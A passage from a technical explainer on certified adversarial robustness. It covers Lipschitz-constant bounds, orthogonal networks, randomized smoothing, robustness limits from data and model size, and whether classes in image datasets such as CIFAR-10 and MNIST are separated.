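Dividing all of a model's scores by a positive number T divides both the score margin and L by T, so the certified radius doesn't change:

(score margin / T) / (√2 · L/T) = (score margin) / (√2 L).

Engineers often divide a trained network's scores by a constant, called a temperature, so that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that this can correct overconfidence but can't make the network more robust. A network with L = 1,000 may be just as robust as one with L = 1.

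The score margin is equally uninformative without L. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same photograph. An ordinary network has a score margin of 10.2, but an alteration of about 0.07 reduces that margin to zero. A network with L = 1 has a score margin of only 0.34, which gives it a certified radius of 0.24.

Limiting L during training changes what the network learns, unlike rescaling a finished model. The usual training loss falls as score margins grow. A network with no limit on L can enlarge these margins by making its scores steeper, without moving the boundary. With L fixed, the score margin at an example can't exceed √2 L times the distance to the boundary, so the network can only achieve a large margin by keeping the boundary far from the example.

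This limit can reduce accuracy if it is too strict. When Chiron and colleagues trained networks with different values of L, the one whose confidence needed no correction had an L of about 32 and was much more accurate than the network with L = 1. The right value depends on the data, the architecture and the scale of the loss.

### Bounding L layer by layer

A feed-forward network applies its layers one after another, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant in Euclidean distance is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1.

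The product is a valid upper bound but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, although the two layers together leave every input unchanged and have a constant of 1. The product is accurate only if consecutive layers stretch the same direction most.

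Many networks also contain residual blocks, which add a layer's output to its input. If the layer has constant 1, the block's constant can be as high as 2, and the bound for 50 such blocks in a row is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) also corrects some published constants for activations. The sigmoid, for instance, has a constant of 1/4, but some earlier work used 1. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, using 1 makes the bound about a million times larger than necessary.

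Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for every network unless P = NP.

### Building networks with L = 1

Engineers can avoid the loose product bound by choosing layers that never increase distances. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the network. An orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input, preserves all distances. With such layers the product bound is tight, and the network doesn't needlessly lose score margin over many layers.

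Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal during training. The first adds a penalty to the loss that pushes each matrix towards orthogonality, but the result is only approximate, so the Lipschitz constant isn't strictly guaranteed. The second trains an unrestricted matrix θ and converts it with a formula whose output is always orthogonal, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. The third starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the training algorithm so that each step keeps them orthogonal.

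The ReLU activation has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but erases differences between negative numbers. Many certified networks instead sort their intermediate values in pairs, which rearranges the numbers without shrinking them.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use the third way, with an approximation that reduces the computation in each step enough for networks with billions of parameters. They also had to replace the filters that image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a filter on a single channel of an image preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. Their network therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position in each layer and combines the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 85.0% to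 62.2%.

### Averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing produces a known Lipschitz constant for any classifier, even one whose inner workings are hidden. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to every number in the input, runs the classifier on many noisy copies and returns the most common answer.

Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that a noisy copy gets the most common and the second most common answer. The function Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. After this conversion, each class's probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/τ as a function of the input, no matter how erratic the original classifier is. Treating the converted probabilities as scores and dividing their margin by 2L gives a certified radius of

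(τ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)).

With τ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. More noise raises the first factor but makes the input harder to recognize, which brings p_A and p_B closer together.

The certificate applies to the majority vote, not the original classifier. It is also probabilistic, because the user can only estimate p_A and p_B from a finite number of noisy copies. According to Hu and colleagues, certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, and users typically accept a failure probability of up to 0.1%. If the network's L is known, certifying an image takes one run, and the certificate has no failure probability. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) calls these two approaches the current best for certifying robustness in Euclidean distance.

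### How much can current networks certify?

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ρ. This is a lower bound on astuteness over the test inputs, because the decision boundary may be farther away than the certified radius. Accuracy under known attacks is an upper bound, because a better attack might find more errors.

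The table gives Hu and colleagues' results for their LipNeXt networks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes. The distances are Euclidean, with each colour value between 0 and 1. "Generated" means the training data also included images made by a diffusion model.

| Data set | Training images | Accuracy | Certified at 0.141 | Certified at 0.282 | Certified at 0.424 |
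|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | original | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | original and generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | original | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | original and generated | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | original | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On the full ImageNet dataset, with 1,000 classes, a network with two billion parameters reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141. A version trained for a radius of 1 had an ordinary accuracy of only 41.0%, but it certified 22.4% of the images at that radius, compared with 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network.

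These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a Euclidean distance of 0.141 allows all of them to change by only 0.0025, which is less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale of a digital image. Attacks on CIFAR-10 commonly change every value by up to 0.031. A Euclidean certificate would need a radius of about 1.7 to cover every such change, four times the largest radius in the table.

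### Language models

Language models are built from transformers, and the standard attention layer in a transformer has no global Lipschitz constant. The layer's output for each token (a word or part of a word) is a weighted average over all the tokens. The weights depend on products of tokens, so the output can be arbitrarily sensitive to small changes when the inputs are large.

Suppose three tokens are single numbers x, t and −t, and the output for the first token is their weighted average, with each weight proportional to e raised to the product of x and that token's value. At x = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. If x rises slightly, weight moves from −t to t, and the output changes at a rate of (1 + 2t²)/3. This rate is 67 for t = 10 and about 6,700 for t = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

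Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a bounded region, but the bounds that Luo and colleagues collect grow with the length of the text and with the square of the inputs' size. Researchers have also replaced the products with other functions. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, design transformers with a built-in Lipschitz constant and prove that these can approximate a broad class of functions that satisfy the same constraint. The theorem doesn't show that training finds a good approximation.

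Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained such models. A transformer with 145 million parameters and L below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required letting the bound on L rise to 10²⁶⁴, which makes any certified radius practically zero. In practice, the network stayed far from that worst case. Its largest internal value in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. But the certified radius is calculated from the bound, so these smaller values don't increase it.

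Text also needs its own measure of distance, because changing a word isn't a small shift in a list of numbers. Brau and colleagues describe a certificate for text classifiers that measures distance in edits. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the standard type for images. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem with attention because it treats the classifier as a black box, but the Gaussian version above applies only to numerical inputs.

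### What the certificate leaves unproved

The certificate follows from the model's weights and its scores at one input. It holds for any training data, any overlap between the classes and any method of choosing the alteration, even if the input is random noise. But it only guarantees that the prediction is constant within the radius. If a network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign with a large score margin, the certificate guarantees the same mistake for every altered version of the image within the radius.

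For a test image with a known label, we can check whether the prediction is correct at the centre of the ball. Whether it is correct throughout the ball depends on the true classes of the other inputs in it, some of which might differ from the image's class. A gap between the classes larger than the certified radius would rule this out.

If the classes overlap, the Lipschitz constant L of the true class probabilities can be used in the same way. The estimates at x may show that one class stays the most probable within a radius of (g − 2ε)/(2L). If the model predicts that class at x, its prediction agrees with the Bayes classifier within the smaller of this radius and the certified one. The certified radius is calculated from the model, but the value of L is assumed.

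Extending certified accuracy from the test set to future inputs also requires assuming that both come from the same distribution. For 10,000 independent test images and a model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the inputs change, for instance because a clinic buys a different heart monitor, each certificate still holds, but certified accuracy may change.

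### Why do trained networks fall short of what separation permits?

If classes are separated, some classifier has astuteness 1 at every radius below half the gap. But the certified accuracies in the table are much lower than 100%, even at small radii. Loose certificates may explain part of the shortfall, but networks also lose much of their accuracy under actual attacks.

A limited ability to represent the right function is an unlikely explanation. For two separated classes, the robust classifier compares an input's distances to each class, and the difference between its scores, after rescaling, has Lipschitz constant 1. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that single-output residual networks with L = 1 can approximate any such function on a bounded region, and one output is enough for two classes. Yang and colleagues constructed networks that are accurate and robust on some real image collections.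 These results show that such networks exist, but ordinary training doesn't necessarily find them.

Yang and colleagues then compared how smooth networks were near the data after training with existing methods on several image collections. The three methods that produced the most robust networks also produced the smoothest scores. They were adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst alterations an attack can find; TRADES, which penalizes predictions that change under alteration; and robust self-training, which adds unlabelled images.

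All three methods left large gaps between training and test images, in both ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed these gaps for TRADES and robust self-training, and improved accuracy, robustness and smoothness on test images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the usual loss of accuracy comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in the data. The dropout result supports this, since a change in training improved accuracy and robustness together, but it doesn't show that better training could close the whole gap with the same amount of data.

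### Robust learning can require far more data

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a problem in which accuracy is easy to achieve and a perfectly robust classifier exists, but no learner can find that classifier from the available data. Each input has d coordinates. The first d − 1 are each 1 or −1, chosen by fair coin tosses, and an unknown rule assigns a label of 1 or −1 to every combination of them. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

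A classifier that uses only the sign of the last coordinate is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can defeat it by moving that coordinate by δ, which sets it to zero. A robust classifier therefore has to use the other coordinates. Inputs with different labels differ in at least one of these coordinates and so are at least 2 apart, which means a classifier can be robust to every alteration smaller than 1. But the rule that assigns labels to combinations of these coordinates is arbitrary, so knowing the label of one combination doesn't help predict the labels of the others.

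With n = 50,000 training examples, Prach and Lampert's construction uses 23 coordinates. The first 22 have about 4.2 million possible combinations, and the training sample covers at most 1.2% of them. For the rest, a learner facing an attack can only guess. Averaged over all possible rules, no learner's astuteness exceeds 50.6%, even though the gap is wide and an accurate classifier is trivial to find.

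The amount of data needed also has a proven upper limit. Suppose inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit cube and some classifier withstands any change of up to δ in each coordinate. The nearest-neighbour rule then reaches 99% expected astuteness at δ/2 with 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d examples, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. This follows from counting cells, as in the earlier bound N/(en), which falls to 1% when n is about 37N. For δ = 0.1 and ten coordinates, that is 370 billion examples.

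The coin-toss problem is a worst case, and real photographs have much more structure. Prach and Lampert looked for signs of the same difficulty in CIFAR-10 by training networks with L = 1 on subsets of different sizes while keeping total computation constant. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141. At that rate, another 20 points would take 16 times as much data, and probably more, because the curve flattens near the top. Extra computation on the same images helped much less.

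CIFAR-10 also contains informative features too faint for a robust classifier to use. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the 512 strongest of the 3,072 components, only about 2% of the variation remained, but an ordinary network still classified about 85% of new images correctly. The 16 strongest components hold about 72% of the variation, yet a network trained on them alone reached 43% on new images. A data set with only these 16 components and the faint ones gave 86% ordinary accuracy and 35% robust accuracy.

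Networks with L = 1 could fit the training images robustly. One had nearly perfect certified accuracy on them even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on new images. In another test, the same architecture reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss. These results make it unlikely that the networks were too restricted to fit the 50,000 training images. Prach and Lampert note that a much larger training set might still need larger networks.

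Generated images provide some of the missing data, which is consistent with the higher certified accuracies in the table, but they have limits. Brau and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 network that did best in tests against attacks used 300 million generated images to reach 74% accuracy, which was not certified. The network's developers project that approaching 90% would take about a billion times as much computation.

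### How many parameters does a robust classifier need?

In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a "law of robustness" relating a model's smoothness to its size. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy training examples, each with d coordinates, with error below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order √(nd/p). A smooth fit therefore requires about nd parameters, although n are usually enough to fit the labels.

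von Berg and colleagues extend the law to classifiers by replacing the Lipschitz constant with the average distance S from an input to the decision boundary. This avoids the problem of rescaling, and it covers transformers, which may have no Lipschitz constant. Leaving out constants and a term that matters only for very small S, their result is that a classifier that fits noisy labels must have

S ≤ √(p/(nd)).

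In rough form, the argument starts from the fact that some of the training labels are noise. For any one classifier with average distance S, picked before seeing the data, the probability of matching that noise is about e^(−ndS²). A family of classifiers is therefore likely to contain a match only if it has at least about e^(ndS²) members. The logarithm of the family's size is roughly the number of parameters, p, so p must be at least about ndS².

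CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. With only 50,000 parameters, S would be at most about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, in units where typical inputs are roughly 1 apart. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the law doesn't specify its constants. If the images occupy a region with fewer dimensions, that smaller number may replace d.

The law depends on three assumptions:

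- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs when d is large. The Gaussian distribution has this property.
- Even the best classifier in the family makes errors at some minimum rate, and the fitted classifier has a clearly lower error on the training data.
- The family of classifiers is finite. von Berg and colleagues also prove a version for infinite families, using score margins in place of distances to the boundary.

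The first two assumptions limit how far the law can explain the shortfall on separated data. Isoperimetry conflicts with a wide gap, because the distance to one class has Lipschitz constant 1 but takes clearly different values on the two classes. If the constant in the isoperimetry condition is 1 and the classes are equally common, the gap can't exceed about 3.3/√d, or 0.06 for CIFAR-10. Von Berg and colleagues note that their result extends to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, such as one for each class, which allow a wide gap.

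The requirement of a minimum error rate is harder to avoid. If the classes are separated, the labels are correct and the family contains a perfect classifier, the minimum error is zero and the law doesn't apply. It can apply to separated classes if some training labels are wrong. Even then, it restricts only classifiers that fit the wrong labels, so one that doesn't fit them could be robust with fewer parameters.

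In von Berg and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had a larger average distance to the boundary and better accuracy on new images. Hu and colleagues found that larger networks improve certified accuracy only with enough data. On 400 classes of ImageNet, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On the much smaller CIFAR-10, without generated images in the training data, increasing the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 0.424 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

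## Are the classes in real data separated?

In standard image collections, training images of different classes are much farther apart than the distance attackers usually move an image. This is weaker evidence of a gap between classes than it seems, because two of the collections would pass the same test with random labels. The evidence that classes overlap is also weak, because one study compared the wrong distances and the published limits on robust accuracy depend on rough estimates of how images are distributed.

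### Gaps measured in four image collections

Yang and colleagues measured the distance from every training and test image to the nearest training image of another class. They used largest-coordinate distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes drawn from ImageNet). The table gives the smallest distances they found and the attack radius researchers usually test. The last column shows the result when they replaced the labels with random ones.

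| Data set | Usual attack radius | Between training images | From test to training images | Between training images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the original labels, every gap is more than twice the attack radius. The gap is about 3 times the radius for SVHN, 7 times for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 36 times for Restricted ImageNet. If the same gaps held between all possible inputs from different classes, some classifier would have astuteness 1 at these radii.

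The gaps for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet hold only with a few images removed. The SVHN training set contains one image twice, labeled 1 in one copy and 5 in the other. Yang and colleagues removed both copies and one very noisy image from the set of 73,257. Restricted ImageNet had three such pairs, each with one copy labeled "cat" and the other "dog", and two very noisy images. With the duplicates included, both gaps are zero.

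Whether the removal is justified depends on what "class" means. If it means the digit on the house, the duplicate is a labelling mistake and a gap may still exist. If it means the label annotators record, such mistakes are part of the distribution, and SVHN has no gap. Three images in 73,257 hardly affect a guarantee about average error, but a guarantee about every input has to hold for them too.

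None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 0.062, twice the attack radius, of a training image of another class. If the test images are independent draws, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of new images lie that close to an existing training image of another class. This doesn't establish a gap between all possible images of different classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the full classes may come close together, but expect this to be too rare to matter on these test sets.

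Their accurate and robust networks provide similar evidence. One kept 99.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, but it had access to the test images during training. This shows that a standard network can fit these images robustly, but not that it could do the same for unseen images.

### Random labels can pass the same test

When labels are assigned at random, the smallest distance between training images of different classes is 0.231 for MNIST and 0.125 for CIFAR-10. Both distances are more than twice the usual attack radius, so the two data sets would count as separated by this test, even though nobody can predict a random label for a new image. Passing the test therefore shows that the sampled images are far from each other, but not that each class has its own region.

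This happens because largest-coordinate distance depends only on the pixel where two images differ most. Two handwritten 4s can be almost the maximum distance of 1 apart if a stroke covers a pixel in one but not in the other.

The real labels give a gap three times as large as random labels do for MNIST, and 1.7 times as large for CIFAR-10. But the average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label is 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones. By this measure, a typical CIFAR-10 image is hardly farther from the other classes than from images in general.

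The random labels also show that the measured gaps are too small for the nearest-neighbour rule's guarantee to cover a typical test image. The guarantee requires a training example closer to the input than the gap. With ten classes, about 90% of the training images have a different random label from a given test image, so the distance to the nearest of them is roughly the distance to the nearest training image of any kind. This distance averages 0.475 for CIFAR-10, more than twice the gap of 0.212, and 0.904 for MNIST, compared with a gap of 0.737. If the measured gaps were exact, a robust classifier would exist, but these samples would still be too sparse for the nearest-neighbour argument to prove that the rule finds it.

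### Half the gap as a radius for noise tests

In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers with random noise up to half the smallest distance between classes. A perfect classifier could withstand this much noise, so they regarded any loss of accuracy from it as avoidable. For the CIFAR-10 training and test images together, they measured a smallest distance of 0.2118, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' figure. Half of that is 0.1059, or 27 steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

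At this noise level, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network fell from 91.7% to 59.3%. A network trained with noise of up to 0.07 scored 88.6% on clean images and 88.3% on noisy ones. Training with noise therefore avoided most of the loss, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by about three percentage points. These results are for random noise, which is much easier to withstand than the worst alteration an attacker can find.

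The ordinary network's accuracy fell steadily as noise increased, to 84.1% at a noise level of 0.05, 76.7% at 0.07 and 37.5% at 0.15. Siedel and colleagues saw nothing unusual at half the gap, where accuracy might have started to collapse if that were an important threshold for trained networks.

The gap was also a poor guide to how much noise to use in training. For CIFAR-10, training noise of 0.01, about a twentieth of the gap, gave the best accuracy on clean images, though it was not significantly better than no noise. For an artificial two-dimensional data set, the best level was 0.007, nearly the whole gap. The smallest gap comes from a single pair of examples, and Siedel and colleagues suggest that most points in the artificial data are much farther from the other class than that pair.

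### Largest distances cannot reveal a gap

Murali and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about MNIST. They drew 1,000 examples from MNIST and from the heartbeat data and measured the Euclidean distance between every pair. The largest distance within a class was about the same as the largest distance overall. They concluded that the classes in both data sets overlap, so they used the Lipschitz assumption instead of assuming a gap.

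A gap depends on the smallest distance between inputs of different classes, so it can't be inferred from the largest distances, which only measure how spread out the inputs are. For example, two parallel lines could each be 10 long and 1 apart, with red dots along one and blue dots along the other. The largest distance within a class would be 10 and the largest overall would be 10.05, but the gap would be 1.

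The test can also make overlapping classes appear separated. Suppose ten classes lie along a line, the first from 0 to 1, the second from 0.9 to 1.9, and so on. The largest distance within a class is 1 and the largest overall is 9.1, so the classes would pass the test even though neighboring classes overlap.

Murali and colleagues should have compared the smallest distances, which were among those they calculated. For MNIST, Yang and colleagues found that training images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart in largest-coordinate distance. Euclidean distance is never smaller than largest-coordinate distance, so these images are at least 0.737 apart in Euclidean distance too.

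The Lipschitz assumption can still hold for MNIST, since separated classes satisfy it if L is large enough. But the value that Murali and colleagues use, 0.03, is too small. Many handwritten digits are unmistakable, so the probability of a given digit should be close to 1 for some images and close to 0 for others. With L = 0.03, a change from 0 to 1 requires a distance of at least 33, and two images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 are never more than 28 apart. Their value for the heartbeats has the same problem.

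Neither study reports the smallest distance between classes for the heartbeats. There is reason to expect some overlap, because one of the five classes consists of fusion beats, in which a normal impulse and one from the ventricles activate the heart at the same time. The trace of a fusion beat can look like anything between a normal beat and a ventricular one.

### Do overlapping classes limit robust accuracy?

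*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) argues more directly that classes overlap. It points out that a photograph loses information, so a picture that looks like a cat may show the back of a dog. It also cites a project in which people relabelled CIFAR-10 images and disagreed on more than a third of them. Their disagreement shows that some labels are doubtful, but it overstates the overlap if people sometimes disagree through carelessness.

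Zhang and Sun then estimate how much the overlap limits robustness. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how the images of each class are distributed. For real images they use a kernel density estimate, which puts a small cloud of probability around every example and adds the clouds together.
2. Blur each distribution over the perturbation radius, because a robust classifier has to give an input's label to every point an attacker can reach from it.
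3. Find the most probable class at each point of the blurred distribution. A point counts as an error if different classes are most probable at places within the radius of it. Elsewhere, only the probability of the less likely classes counts as error.

Subtracting the total error from 100% gives a ceiling on robust accuracy for any classifier. For CIFAR-10 and a largest-coordinate radius of 2/255 (0.0078), the ceiling is 67.49%. According to Zhang and Sun, the best certified accuracy at this radius rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. They estimate that the Bayes classifier's error on unaltered images is 3.1% to 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images. Most of the 32.51% total error for CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the alterations.

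The method gives plausible results on an artificial data set of two half-moons, where the distribution is known exactly. The ceiling there is 85.72%, and a network reached a certified accuracy of 84.24%.

For photographs, the ceiling depends on the size of the clouds in the first step. CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart. If each cloud extended at most 0.09 from its image in any coordinate, the estimated classes would be at least 0.032 apart, and the ceiling at a radius of 0.0078 would be 100%. Wider clouds overlap and lower the ceiling. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so 5,000 training images per class are too few to determine much about the true distribution between the examples.

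The formula can also give a ceiling that is too low even when the distribution is known. It counts errors over the blurred distribution, although an attacker starts from an original input, so some inputs are in effect altered twice. The separated line of dots has no inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. If alterations are at most 0.4, a boundary at zero classifies every altered dot correctly, so astuteness is 100%, but the formula gives a ceiling of 95%. The formula allows full astuteness only if the gap is at least three times the perturbation radius, but any gap more than twice the radius is enough.

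Results from trained networks also cast doubt on the 67.49% ceiling. The CIFAR-10 network trained with 300 million generated images kept 74% accuracy under attacks of up to 0.031, four times the radius in Zhang and Sun's calculation. The 74% was not certified, so the true figure may be lower, but the ceiling can hold only if the attacks missed errors on about one in eleven of the images that appear robust.

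The estimated error on unaltered images also looks too high. Networks have exceeded 99% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set since about 2020, which would be very unlikely if the Bayes classifier were wrong 3% of the time on those labels.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, relax the robustness requirement by letting the prediction change at up to 10% of the points within the radius. For the image collections, this raises the upper bound on accuracy by more than 27%, nearly to the bound for unaltered images.

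They explain this by showing that, under the best possible rule, an input that meets the relaxed requirement is still fully robust within a smaller radius. For largest-coordinate alterations of up to ρ and d coordinates, this radius is

ρ · (1 − 0.2^(1/d)).

With 3,072 coordinates, it is about 1/1,900 of ρ, so meeting the relaxed requirement takes very little strict robustness. The ceiling for strict robustness is therefore low mainly because of rare worst-case alterations, and much less because of doubt about the original images' labels. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that their calculation needs the true class probabilities, which may be hard to obtain.

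### A small change in pixels can change the class

Even a correctly measured gap is useful only if the distance reflects what makes two images different. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues tested this with invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs altered enough that people see a different class while the network keeps its old answer. They made these from MNIST digits by changing each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4, and some of the networks they fooled had certificates covering these changes. The certificates were correct that the predictions would not change, but those predictions were now wrong.

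If each pixel can change by up to 0.4, a black pixel can become dark grey and a white one light grey. This is enough to add a faint bar to the top of a 1, so that it reads as a 7. If each pixel can change by up to 0.5, any digit can become a uniform grey square.

Half the measured MNIST gap is 0.37, so by Yang and colleagues' theorem, a classifier could be robust at a radius of 0.36 without misclassifying any of the MNIST images. But it would have to keep the original label for some altered images that people read as a different digit. This counts as success under the theorem because the correct label is always that of the original image. If a digit with a faint extra bar can occur naturally, the true gap is smaller than the measured one. At the usual MNIST attack radius of 0.1, such changes are much harder to make.

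Two images of the same class can also be far apart in pixel distance. Shifting a sharply drawn digit sideways by one pixel can change some pixels from black to white, which makes the largest-coordinate distance 1. That is larger than the gap between digits of different classes, but people would still read the shifted image as the same digit.

It is also hard to infer the gap in one distance from the gap in another. For CIFAR-10, the measured gap of 0.212 guarantees only that training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart in Euclidean distance. Half of that, 0.106, is below 0.141, the smallest Euclidean radius for which researchers usually report certified accuracy. The actual Euclidean gap is probably much larger, because two photographs rarely differ in only one colour value. It could be as large as 11.7, the Euclidean distance if all 3,072 values differed by 0.212. Finding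 the actual gap requires a separate measurement.

Murali and colleagues describe the limits of Euclidean distance in high dimensions as an open problem for their classifier. A distance that better matches human judgement could help, but it would alter the gap and the Lipschitz constant, and a guarantee would cover only changes that are small in the new distance. Yang and colleagues caution that pixel distances capture only a small part of the possible attacks.

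### What evidence would settle the question?

No finite sample can prove that a gap exists, but a single pair of correctly labelled inputs from different classes refutes a claimed gap if they are closer together than that gap. The most informative test is therefore to look for borderline cases. A handwritten 4 gradually becomes a 9 as its top closes. If people sometimes write the shapes in between, the two classes have no gap, even if no such shape appears in MNIST. Yang and colleagues note that standard image collections are quite clean and mostly lack such cases, and they warn that curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security. A machine that reads real forms can't exclude difficult handwriting as the curators of a benchmark can.

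For photographs, the labels have to come from something other than the small image. Researchers could take detailed photographs of known animals, shrink them to the size of CIFAR-10 images, and look for nearly identical results from different species. This would measure how much information the shrinking destroys, separately from how often people mislabel images. The equivalent test for heartbeats would be to have several cardiologists relabel the closest pairs of beats with different labels.

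The proposed ceiling on robust accuracy is easier to test because refuting it doesn't require an estimate of how images are distributed. A network would refute it by reaching a certified accuracy clearly above 67.49% on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value can change by up to 2/255.

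## Can the constants be learned from data, or done without?

A sample can refute an assumed Lipschitz constant or gap, but it can't confirm one. So if an error bound for a single input depends on L or γ, the value of that constant has to come from outside the data. Many guarantees about averages over inputs don't require such a value.

### Why the natural estimates err on the unsafe side

The natural estimate of L is the steepest slope between any two observed points, where the slope is the change in the function divided by the distance between the points. No slope can exceed L, so this estimate is too low unless the slope between some observed pair equals L. The natural estimate of γ is the sample gap, which is never smaller than the true gap. Both errors are unsafe, because the guarantees need an L at least as large as the true one and a γ no larger than the true one.

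Suppose we knew the exact class probability in the logistic example at points 0.2 apart, one of them on the boundary. With k = 4, the steepest slope between neighbouring points is 0.95, close to the true L of 1. With k = 40, it is 2.5 while the true L is 10, because nearly all of the curve's rise happens in the gaps on either side of the boundary point.

The sample gap can fail in the same way. If a borderline kind of input has probability 1/(10n), a sample of n examples misses it about 90% of the time, and the gap looks wider than it is.

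Keslin (2026) states in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that, for simulations with noisy output, nobody can estimate an upper bound on L without sampling every input, because L is a maximum over all inputs. Keslin instead estimates a lower bound, which is the smallest constant for which some function plausibly fits the measurements. The true L is at least this large with a chosen level of confidence, and the bound approaches L as the number of sampled inputs grows.

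### Multiplying by a safety factor

In 1973 the mathematician R. G. Strongin proposed multiplying the steepest observed slope by a factor r greater than 1:

L̂ = r · (largest observed slope).

In the logistic example, r = 1.06 is enough for the gentle curve, but the steep one needs r = 4. The right factor depends on how much the slope can change between sampled points, which can't be determined from the sampled values.

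A bound on the second derivative would settle it. Suppose the slope of a function on a line changes by at most M per unit of distance, and the sampled points are h apart. The steepest point lies between two neighbouring samples. The average slope between those samples is at least L − Mh/2, since the slope can't fall away from its peak any faster than M allows. Therefore

L ≤ (largest observed slope) + Mh/2.

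For the curve with k = 40, M is about 154. Points 0.2 apart give an upper bound of 17.9, and points 0.01 apart give 10.6. Both bounds are valid, but they replace the unknown Lipschitz constant with another unknown constant, M.

Some engineering problems do supply such a constant. Murali and colleagues give the example of a motor, whose maximum torque limits how abruptly its motion can change, but they note that nothing comparable limits how abruptly a class probability can change. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) offers an estimator with finite-sample guarantees, but according to Murali and colleagues these guarantees also assume bounded higher derivatives.

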